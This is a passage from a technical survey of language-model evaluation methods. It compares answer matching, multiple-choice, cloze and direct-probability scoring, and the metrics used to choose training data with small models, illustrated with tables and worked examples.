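A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion, and the comparison is fair because both graded the same replies. The multiple-choice figure is harder to interpret. The model answered a different prompt that included the options, so low agreement doesn't mean that anyone graded a reply incorrectly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. This shows that picking the right answer and producing it are different abilities, and which one to treat as the ground truth depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

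MATH suits matching unusually well because its answers are short and exact. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, Chandak and colleagues had people grade the replies, and recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores and judging without a reference agreed poorly with the human grades.

Chandak and colleagues report that several models move significantly in the rankings when they write answers without seeing options. One would expect this if some models gain more than others from comparing options or eliminating bad ones. The researchers also found that benchmarks which look nearly solved as multiple choice have more room for improvement when models write their answers, and that running a benchmark with answer matching cost no more than running it as multiple choice.

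Existing multiple-choice questions need some work before an evaluator can use them without their options. Some make no sense without the options, and others have several good answers but only one reference answer. Chandak and colleagues filtered out such questions for their human study, and suggest rewriting questions or supplying several reference answers. Filtering changes the test, so to measure the effect of hiding the options, an evaluator has to compare the new score with the multiple-choice score on the same subset.

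Matching is also unsuitable for some tasks. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a correct graph may look nothing like the reference graph, and comparing the two is harder than checking for a cycle. When a program can verify an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the evaluator needs neither answer options nor a matcher.

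## Separating knowledge from skill at answering

A model that gets a question wrong may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail at answering. Its probabilities sometimes favour the right answer even when the answer it generates is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as knowledge.

### Two views of a wrong answer

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that direct probabilities can reveal knowledge that prompting misses. In their example, an evaluator can test whether a model has learned that the verb agrees with "keys" by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The evaluator could instead quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next, but the model must then also interpret the question and report on a sentence, and it may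 fail at either step. Hu and Levy relate this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows of a language) and performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion).

The opposing view is that a model shouldn't be credited with an ability it can't use when asked. Hu and Levy cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He reasons that people can recover from a language error if they have more time, whereas a model computes its next-word probabilities in the same way however long it has. That reasoning is less convincing now, because models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes, but doesn't endorse, a related argument that evaluators should test a model's grammar as they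 test a person's, by asking about sentences. A practical argument is that someone who relies on a model's answers gains nothing from a fact that shows up only in its probabilities.

The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what "knowledge" means. But the first view also implies that the extra work of answering a question lowers scores, especially for weak models, and experiments can test this.

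### Asking about language

Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. In each experiment, they compared a direct probability with three ways of asking the question in words.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | 384 factual sentences and 222 news openings | probability of the real last word | which word comes next |
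| Compare two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | which word is more probable | which word is more likely |
| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" or "have studied" | which sentence is more probable | whether each sentence is good English |
| Compare two sentences | the same 735 pairs | which sentence is more probable | which sentence is better |

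Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The clearest exception was a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence about 60% of the time when scored by direct probability and 80% when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

The third task gives the direct method an advantage, because it only has to rank two sentences, while the model has to judge each one separately. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.7 for the faulty one. It ranks them correctly but accepts both, so it gets half the credit. In the fourth task, where the prompt showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

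Direct scoring depends on closely matched sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar, so a grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. It offers this as a reply to critics who say that if probability measured grammar, some threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Comparing two sentences with almost the same message largely removes the message's effect. Facts are harder to test this way, because changing a sentence from true to false changes its message.

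### Task demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes its main idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Speaking is a task demand here, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weak models most, so the gap between scores on an undemanding test and a demanding one would shrink as models grew.

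The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On number puzzles and trick questions, they compared having a model choose an answer with having it write one. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people think of $3 first. On two other tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and recognising the grammatical sentence in a pair, they compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking it a question.

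The gap tended to shrink as models got larger on all four tasks. The effect was statistically significant for number puzzles (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions, where larger models strongly favored the intuitive wrong answer. In the Pythia models, however, the gap was fairly constant on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on number puzzles and word prediction. The ability appeared earlier in training on the undemanding test, much as cloze scores on MMLU rise before lettered-choice scores.

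Comparing choosing with writing is flawed because a model can guess when it chooses but will almost never write the right answer by luck. Hu and Frank measure the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose a small model knows nothing, and gets 50% by choosing between two answers and 2% by writing. Its gap is 0 − (−3.89) = 3.89. A large model that gets 90% and 80% has a gap of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The larger model has the smaller gap, as predicted, even though the small model had no hidden ability. The grammar results avoid this problem, since guessing gives 50% under both methods, but they are the weakest of the three significant results. The word-prediction result is stronger, though developers train these models on that task.

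### When asking works better

Larger models can score higher when they are asked questions than when they are scored by direct probabilities. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs. Direct probabilities were more accurate than questions for models below 70 billion parameters and less accurate for the rest. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

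Song and colleagues then checked whether a model's answers draw on the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The answers predicted those probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a nearly identical model trained from a different random starting point. This counts against the idea that a prompted answer is just a noisy report of the model's sentence probabilities, although failing to find a link is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

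Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case where direct probabilities can understate a model's ability. The test was whether models know which word to stress. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" isn't. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models on 282 such pairs, using capitals, bold type and other marks for stress. Direct probabilities were more accurate than chance for every model, and more accurate than prompting for the small ones. But Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% when prompted to choose between the two sentences, well above its direct score.

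Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom add capitals or bold type without being asked, so their probabilities for such sentences are unreliable. Replacing the usual marks with random symbols supported this explanation, as direct scores generally fell more than choice scores and the number of cases in which choosing significantly beat direct scoring rose from five to twelve.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* shows how much three scores can differ for the same model. It prompts models with each of its 1,444 sentence pairs in both orders. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, gives the expected accuracy if the model answers once with the sentences in random order. A model that picks the same letter in both orders is right in one and wrong in the other.

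| Model | Sentence probabilities, % correct | Letter probabilities averaged over both orders, % correct | One answer in a random order, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 80.1 | 84.6 | 59.6 |
| Lapa 12B, base | 88.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Lapa 12B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 98.6 | 78.3 |

Lapa is a version of Gemma with further training on Ukrainian. Its base and instruction-tuned versions score almost the same on sentence probabilities, so they differ mainly in how well they answer. Gemma's score of 84.6% probably reflects real information about the sentences in its letter probabilities, which its position preference hides when the model answers only once. The study attributes the score to a strong position preference, but a constant preference would cancel out in the average and leave a score of about 50%.

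Sentence probabilities also reflect what people usually write, which may not be what the rules require. Standard Ukrainian uses a special form, the vocative, to address someone by name. The 19 models in the study gave the vocative the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% for the correct verb form. The instruction-tuned Lapa did so in 58% of the vocative pairs. Yet when the evaluators averaged its letter probabilities, it made only about 20 errors on the whole test. Even if all of those errors were in the 300 vocative pairs, it got at least 93% of them right. An evaluator who relied only on sentence probabilities would underestimate its knowledge of the rule.

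### Ranking statements across 95 models

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares direct scoring with prompting on factual and reasoning questions. The study tested 95 open-weight models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro.

For each question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b turned every option into a declarative statement. A question about what type of water formation clouds form, for instance, becomes "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the options. Each tested model then processed the statements separately, without the question or the other options, and the program picked the one with the lowest perplexity. For a text *y* of *N* tokens with log-likelihood log *P*(*y*), perplexity is

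$$\text{perplexity}(y) = e^{-\log P(y)/N}$$

A three-token text with a log-likelihood of −4.605 has a perplexity of 4.64. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice among 4.64 equally likely tokens. The statement with the lowest perplexity also has the highest token-normalized score.

The prompted test gave the model the question and all the options, and required it to reply with only the letter. A program searched each reply for a letter or the text of an option, and counted replies with several answers as errors.

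Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted scores. Instruction tuning had little effect on it. Prompted accuracy rose sharply with size. Small models often did worse when prompted than on the statements, while large ones did much better. The size at which prompted accuracy overtook statement accuracy was smaller for instruction-tuned models than for base models. It also depended on the dataset, and was larger for SciQ, a set of science questions on which statement accuracy was already 65% to 85%.

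In an earlier control experiment with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues used hybrid scoring and compared the perplexities of the option texts. The resulting scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy, and the slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). That doesn't prove the slopes are equal, and the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.54). Still, the result suggests that statement accuracy more likely levels off because the models don't see the question and its options than because of likelihood scoring itself.

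Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how models turn their preferences into answers, and changes the underlying probabilities much less. The results for Lapa suggest the same. But part of the levelling off may come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as those Borchmann found in ARC. A model could do badly on these questions when tested with statements, however much it knew.

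Like other token-normalized scores, perplexity can favour longer options, even when the statements share most of their words. Suppose the statements about the grease fire share an opening of 12 tokens with a log-likelihood of −30.0. If "water" adds one token with a log-likelihood of −2.4, its statement has a perplexity of 12.1. If "a wet T-shirt" adds five tokens with a total log-likelihood of −7.5, its statement has a perplexity of 9.1. The second statement is chosen because its perplexity is lower, although the model gives "water" about 160 times the probability. Bondielli and colleagues compared the length of each statement with that of its source question and answer, but this doesn't show whether the competing statements were equally long.

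The shared words can also make a strong preference look weak. For most models, the average difference in perplexity between the best two statements was close to zero, which Bondielli and colleagues take as a sign of weak preferences. But if two statements share 50 tokens and end in single tokens whose probabilities differ by a factor of ten, their perplexities might be 10.0 and 10.5.

The scoring also didn't correct for fluency, so a false statement could score highest because its wording was more common. PMI scoring tries to reduce this problem. The generated statements seem sound. In a sample of 900, two language models judged that 99% kept the meaning of the question and answer, and in 95% of the sampled questions all the statements had the same structure. The program discarded a question when the number of statements didn't match the number of options, which happened most often on the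 difficult MMLU-Pro.

Bondielli and colleagues intended to exclude models that reason before answering and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two of their 95 models are mixture-of-experts models, both versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that is too few to have shaped the overall trend. The lack of reasoning models matters more in 2026, when the leading models usually reason before they answer. Reasoning models would probably score even higher when prompted, and statement ranking would give them no chance to reason.

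### Facts that a model never writes

A model may also store a fact that neither its probabilities nor its answers reveal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing.

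They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The result depends on how the evaluator scores an answer. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number. Six candidate answers, two of them correct, give eight pairs, and these are the results for Gemma:

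| How each answer gets its score | Pairs in the right order, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 |
| Token-normalized score | 2 |
| Probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct | 5 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activations | 8 |

On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the best of the other three methods. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

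Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled answers to other questions, so the classifier didn't learn these facts from its training. The results are good evidence that the model contains the information. A supporter of the stricter view could accept this and still deny that the model knows the fact, because the model never uses the information to answer.

### Comparing a model with people

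The scoring method also affects claims that a model understands language as people do. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* compares five methods on four models (two versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 XL), using the same questions about irony, metaphor, humour, deceit and three other aspects of conversation. People had answered these questions by choosing from a list.

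The first method let the model write an answer, the second scored the option texts (with or without corrections for length and prior preference), and the third scored the option labels. The fourth asked the model to rate each option from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for ratings 1 to 5 give a score of 3.5. The fifth compared numerical representations of the prompt and the option.

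No method was best throughout. Scoring labels worked best for three of the models, while written answers did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For the other version of GPT-3.5, the best method varied by aspect of conversation. Each aspect had only 20 to 40 questions, so some of this variation could be due to chance.

The study also measured how well each method predicted the human answers. Suppose 90 of 100 people choose the intended meaning. If one scoring method has the model choosing it 60% of the time, the log-likelihood of the human answers is 90 × log 0.6 + 10 × log 0.4 = −55.1. If another method has the model choosing it 90% of the time, the log-likelihood is −32.5, a much better fit. Changing the method could therefore make the same model look more or less human. A model that chose the intended meaning every time would have perfect accuracy but the worst possible fit, because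 it would give the ten other human answers a probability of zero. In this study, accuracy and fit mostly rose together because no model beat people on every aspect, but they may not do so for stronger models.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that giving a model the same instructions as the human participants lets researchers compare the replies directly. But models sometimes give answers that aren't permitted, and the result then depends on how the researcher extracts an answer. Researchers who compare models with people should choose the scoring method before seeing the results, and report how much the conclusion changes under at least one other method.

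### Matching the score to the claim

A reader can test a statement about what a model knows by identifying which of four claims it is, then asking whether the published score is relevant to that claim.

| Claim about the model | Score that bears on it | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| It stores the fact | a classifier that reads its internal activations, tested on facts outside the classifier's training data | patterns that the classifier learned from its labels |
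| It prefers the true sentence | log-likelihoods of closely matched true and false sentences | length, fluency and how common the wording is |
| It picks the true answer from a list | its choice of letter, with the options in several orders | position preference and clues in the options |
| It states the fact when asked | its written answer without options, matched to a reference | refusals, unclear questions and matching errors |

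Pythia-6.7B's near-chance lettered score on ARC-Challenge, for example, is evidence only about the third claim, and its higher cloze score suggests that it had learned some of the science. But someone who wants a model to answer pupils' questions has no reason to choose this one until it passes a test of the fourth claim.

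## Choosing a scoring rule for models still in training

Before training a large base model, developers train small models on different datasets and choose the dataset whose model scores best. These small models write poor answers and can rarely handle lettered options, so developers usually score them by the probabilities they assign to possible answers. The scoring rule therefore affects which dataset developers use to train the large model.

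### From small models to a large one

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable such decisions are in *Signal and Noise*. They used models trained on 25 datasets, in sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the two small models ranked in the same order as the two 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, and chance would give 50%.

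Decision accuracy carries the same information as Kendall's τ. If 80% of pairs keep their order and 20% swap, τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

### Two rankings of the same six models

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues examine how much these rankings depend on the evaluator's choices. They tested 26 models on 80 tasks. Each model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Models for the same language differ only in their training data, which is either ordinary web text or machine-translated English. The researchers varied eight aspects of the setup: the format, the correction, the metric, the number of worked examples, the prompts, the rescaling of scores, the averaging over tasks and, for written answers, the decoding.

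Two of the setups rank six Norwegian models very differently. Both use five worked examples and keep the best result from several prompts.

| Aspect | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | cloze | lettered |
| Correction | none | division by characters |
| Metric | accuracy | answer probability |
| Rescaling | guessing becomes 0, a perfect score 1 | standard deviations from the task's average |
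| Averaging | over categories of tasks | over single tasks |

The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web dataset, comes first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text move from the bottom to the top. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, 12 swap order and 3 keep it, so Kendall's τ between the two final rankings is (3 − 12) / 15 = −0.6. A developer could defend either setup, but the choice would change which data they train the large model on.

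The setups differ in all five rows, so no single choice explains the reversal. The character correction probably did little by itself, since the letters in setup B are all the same length. The combination of letters and answer probability may have mattered more. Few models this small have learned to match letters with answers, and the probability a model assigns to the correct letter depends heavily on how likely it is to produce a letter at all. Setup B may therefore favour datasets that happen to contain many lettered quizzes. Its rescaling also gives every task the same spread, so a task where the models differ by one point counts as much as one where they differ by twenty.

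The study doesn't establish which ranking is right. That would require large models trained on the same six datasets.

### Three metrics for one question

The metric turns the scores of the options into a mark for the question. Let $s_i$ be the score of option *i* after any correction, and $s_c$ the score of the correct option. Qian and colleagues compare three metrics:

$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_c \text{ is the highest score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

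$$\text{conditional answer probability} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} \qquad\qquad \text{answer probability} = e^{s_c}$$

With uncorrected scores, the answer probability is simply the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The conditional answer probability is that option's share of the total for all the options. Here are invented figures for one four-option question at four points in training:

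| Checkpoint | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Accuracy | Conditional answer probability | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Between the first and third checkpoints, the probability of the correct option rises sixfold while accuracy stays at zero. Accuracy then jumps to one after a much smaller change. If most questions in a benchmark are still at the stage shown in the first three rows, the benchmark's accuracy stays flat while the model improves. Questions near the point where accuracy changes also switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to another, which adds noise. Heineman and colleagues saw ARC-Challenge accuracy vary over a range of 1.7 points in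 the last 30 checkpoints of some 1-billion-parameter models.

Answer probability has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when the model hasn't become better at choosing the right answer. Suppose a model learns that answers to a certain kind of question are usually place names, and the probabilities of all four options double. Answer probability doubles, but accuracy and conditional answer probability don't change because the options' probabilities relative to each other are the same.

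### The probabilities of the wrong options

Developers also want to use smaller models' results to predict how a large model will score, but this is hard when the metric is accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of base models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly each metric correlated with training compute.

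On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. This share was only about 40% for the conditional answer probability, and it was lower still for accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among three wrong options, but wrong if one of them gets all of it. To predict accuracy, a developer would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these changes don't cancel out over many questions, because a change matters only where a wrong option is close in probability to the correct one.

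Smoothness alone does not make a metric's scores predictable. Conditional answer probability is smooth, but it loses much of its relationship with compute because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Answer probability leaves those out and keeps the relationship. This makes it more predictable, but it no longer measures whether the model can tell the right option from the wrong ones, which is how a multiple-choice question tests knowledge.

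### Criteria for a useful signal

Since nobody knows the right ranking in advance, Qian and colleagues judge each setup by three properties of its scores:

| Criterion | How they calculate it |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | the rank correlation between training progress and score, averaged over the models |
| Non-randomness | the best model's final score minus the score from guessing, divided by the noise in the last five checkpoints |
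| Ranking consistency | the average Kendall's τ between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the first half of training |

For example, if the best model scores 31% on a four-option test and the noise is 1.5 points, non-randomness is (31 − 25) / 1.5 = 4.

They then compare pairs of setups that differ in only one aspect. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the better value, averaged over the three criteria. An option that made no difference would have a win rate of 50%. To see whether the results hold for larger models, they repeat the analysis on checkpoints of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

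| Option | Win rate, 2B models, % | Win rate, larger models, % |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze scoring | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered scoring | 20 | 38 |
| A single prompt instead of several | 37 | 35 |

Each setup in the Norwegian reversal uses an option that does badly on small models, accuracy in setup A and answer letters in setup B. Combining the best option for each aspect gives cloze scoring, answer probability, division by characters, five worked examples and several prompts. This combination ranks sixth among the 264 setups that all four languages share.

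For the larger models, the win rate of accuracy on monotonicity rises from 9% to 53%, and the win rate of lettered scoring on ranking consistency rises from 33% to 71%. The change fits OLMES's finding that a model learns to use answer letters only after a lot of training. For Norwegian, all three ways of choosing a setup led to hybrid scoring with the larger models.

PMI scoring changes the most, with a win rate on non-randomness of 66% for the 2B models and 17% for the larger ones. Even for the small models, its win rate on monotonicity is only 18%. Combining PMI with answer probability may be part of the trouble. The combined score is the factor by which the question raises an option's probability, which can be very large (about 1,100 for the metal lid in the grease-fire example), so a few such questions can dominate an average. The study also calculated the baseline with no prompt, which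 Holtzman and colleagues had found unstable.

The evidence for larger models is limited. Three models make only three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers Kendall's τ from 1 to 0.33. The study calls these differences suggestive. The overall ranking of setups also changed a lot with model size. Correlations between the small and larger models ranged from 0.30 for Norwegian to 0.66 for Finnish.

### Checking small models against larger ones

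Qian and colleagues look for a stable signal within a training run, whereas Heineman and colleagues compare small models with larger ones. Heineman and colleagues define signal as the gap between the best and worst models on a benchmark, and noise as the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of a run, both divided by the average score. HellaSwag has little noise, but its scores for different datasets are close together. ARC-Challenge separates the datasets better but is noisier. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79, better than either measure alone.

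They then replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is for its length:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{bytes in the answer}}$$

Lower bits per byte is better. For plain English, bits per byte is nearly the same measure as character-normalized answer probability, which equals 2 to the power of minus the bits per byte. "A metal lid", with a log-likelihood of −6.3 and 12 characters, has 0.76 bits per byte and an answer probability of 0.59. The two measures can still rank models differently after averaging, because a very improbable answer affects average bits per byte more than it affects average answer probability.

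These are some of the decision accuracies when models of 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models with 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Usual metric, % | Bits per byte, % |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| Social IQa | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH (written solutions) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Average score on 30 benchmarks | 77.0 | 83.7 |

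On Minerva MATH, the usual metric is about as accurate as a coin toss because the small models solve almost nothing. On the 30-benchmark average, bits per byte gets 20 more of the 300 pairs right than the usual metric does. But when Heineman and colleagues extrapolated from small models to one with 13 billion parameters, switching to bits per byte raised the prediction error on the reading test SQuAD from 7.6% to 27.8%.

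Averaging the scores of a model's last checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, also raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% in a test with 60-million-parameter models. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. Many of the noisiest subjects also had high error rates in their answer keys.

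The paper's formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the table's last column shows only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. A developer who wants the large model to answer questions correctly also needs to know whether bits per byte predicts correct answers.

### A clear signal can be the wrong one

Qian and colleagues also note that a setup can do well on all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability, or miss differences between datasets that matter later. Their recipe selects setups with a clear signal, which are not necessarily the most valid measures of a model's quality.

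For the larger models, answer probability has a win rate of 44% on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency. Its average across the three criteria is 63%, so its win rate on non-randomness must be about 93%, and nearly all of its remaining advantage comes from that criterion. But the study sets the guessing level for answer probability at zero, which almost any model can beat. In the grease-fire example, the log-likelihood of "a metal lid" after "Answer:" alone was −13.3. Dividing by 12 characters and exponentiating gives an answer probability of 0.33 for a model that hasn't seen the question. For larger models, the study is therefore weak evidence for preferring answer probability to accuracy.

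The study found a similar problem with using only the best score from several prompts. This gave higher non-randomness than averaging the prompts in 80% of comparisons, but the best of several noisy scores tends to exceed their average even when the model is guessing. The accuracy gap between the two methods was already 3.0 points after 2 billion tokens of training, compared with 5.3 at the end.

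Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, tested validity more directly. They followed eight base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through training and compared two cheap measures with the accuracy of the models' written answers. One was the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone. The other had the model choose between the correct answer and some wrong ones, using length-normalized cloze scoring. The table gives the average correlation with written accuracy over the checkpoints of each model:

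| Benchmark | Correct answer alone | Choice among answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | −0.19 | 0.86 |

On TriviaQA, the models tended to give correct answers lower probability as they got better at writing them. This correlation is uncertain because each model has few checkpoints, but a developer who relied on the probability of the correct answer could have chosen the worse model. Scoring models by having them choose among answers worked well on all four benchmarks.

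The prompts may explain this. GSM8K was the only benchmark with worked examples. Without examples, a better model may assign more probability to a full sentence where the answer key has only "Norway", so the probability of the bare word falls. That would also fit the Oslo results, in which five examples beat none on monotonicity in 84% of comparisons for the small models. Answer probability can still be useful, but this is a good reason to give examples and to check the measure against written answers as soon as the models can produce them.

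The TriviaQA result contradicts Heineman and colleagues less than it seems to. They found that using bits per byte raised decision accuracy on the same benchmark from 68.3% to 85.3%. A measure can rank models consistently across sizes and still move differently during training from the accuracy of their written answers.

### Corrections in different languages

The criteria used in Oslo come largely from FineTasks, a set of tests described in Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*. To find tests that work early in training, Hugging Face trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, tried 185 tasks in nine languages, and kept 96 of the tasks. It used cloze scoring to select the tasks and lettered scoring to compare finished models.

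No correction was best throughout. One could give steadier progress during training while another gave less noise. A summary of the advice in *DCAD-2000* (2025), a paper on a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, recommends:

- raw scores when the options vary little
- PMI for difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks
- length normalization as the most reliable choice overall.

It adds that the best choice depends more on the language than on the task, and suggests taking the higher of the character-normalized and token-normalized accuracies. This is convenient for a language nobody has studied, but it inflates scores slightly, for the same reason that reporting only the best prompt's score does.

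Qian and colleagues also find that dividing by character count is the best correction overall, but its win rate for the small models is only 55%. The exception was Spanish, where PMI had the higher win rate. PMI scores were available for only 5 of the 11 multiple-choice tasks there, so some of its success may come from the choice of tasks.

Tests can also behave differently across languages. Hugging Face found that XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, worked in six of seven languages but not in Chinese. Three other implementations had failed before the company found one that worked in Chinese, written by native speakers. So a developer can't assume that a setup chosen for English will work in other languages.

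Other projects have adopted similar criteria. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used them to pick tests for comparing Arabic, Hindi and Turkish datasets. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) asked entrants to design tests for early training and scored the tests on smooth progress and consistent rankings. It also scored them on whether they fit scientific knowledge, which partly addresses the problem of a clear but irrelevant signal.

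### How OLMo 3 changed metrics as it grew

*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, used separate sets of tests for small and large models. Experiments with models below about 1 billion parameters used bits per byte on the correct answers. Decisions about the final training run used ordinary benchmark scores, including lettered scoring for ARC, MMLU and PIQA. To decide where each metric was informative, the developers examined 25 small models and 70 open models across a very wide range of training computation.

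The team used bits per byte to choose the mixture of training data. They first trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mixture of sources. Their rule of thumb was five models for every source or topic, so 24 topics would need about 120 models. For each task, they then fitted a statistical model that predicts bits per byte from the mixture. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average, while limiting how often any text could repeat. Accuracy would have been little help because models this small are close to guessing on many benchmarks.

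The team removed BoolQ from its tests because most models switched between favouring "yes" and "no" from one checkpoint to the next, so the scores reflected the current preference more than comprehension. Where possible, the team also ran noisy tasks on all their questions instead of samples of 1,000. It reported some tasks separately so that their noise would not dominate the average.

The OLMo 3 team kept four benchmarks aside until the release to guard against tuning the model to its own tests. The results suggest that this was worthwhile. OLMo 3 32B leads Marin 32B, another open model, by 12.6 points on the mathematics tests used in development but by only 2.9 on the held-out mathematics test, so a developer who saw only the development scores would have expected a much larger advantage. Tuning may not be the reason, since the tests also differ in content and difficulty, and on code the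 7B version's lead over Marin 8B was larger in held-out testing (11.3 points) than in development (9.3).

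## Comparing a model before and after a change

Developers often test a model before and after changing it, for example by compressing it to run on a cheaper computer or training it to remove some dangerous knowledge. Even if they use the same questions, prompts and scoring rule both times, flaws in the test may affect the two scores differently and so not cancel out. This is because the change may alter how the model responds to the test format as well as the knowledge being tested.

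### True change and instrument change

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (November 2026) split the measured change in two:

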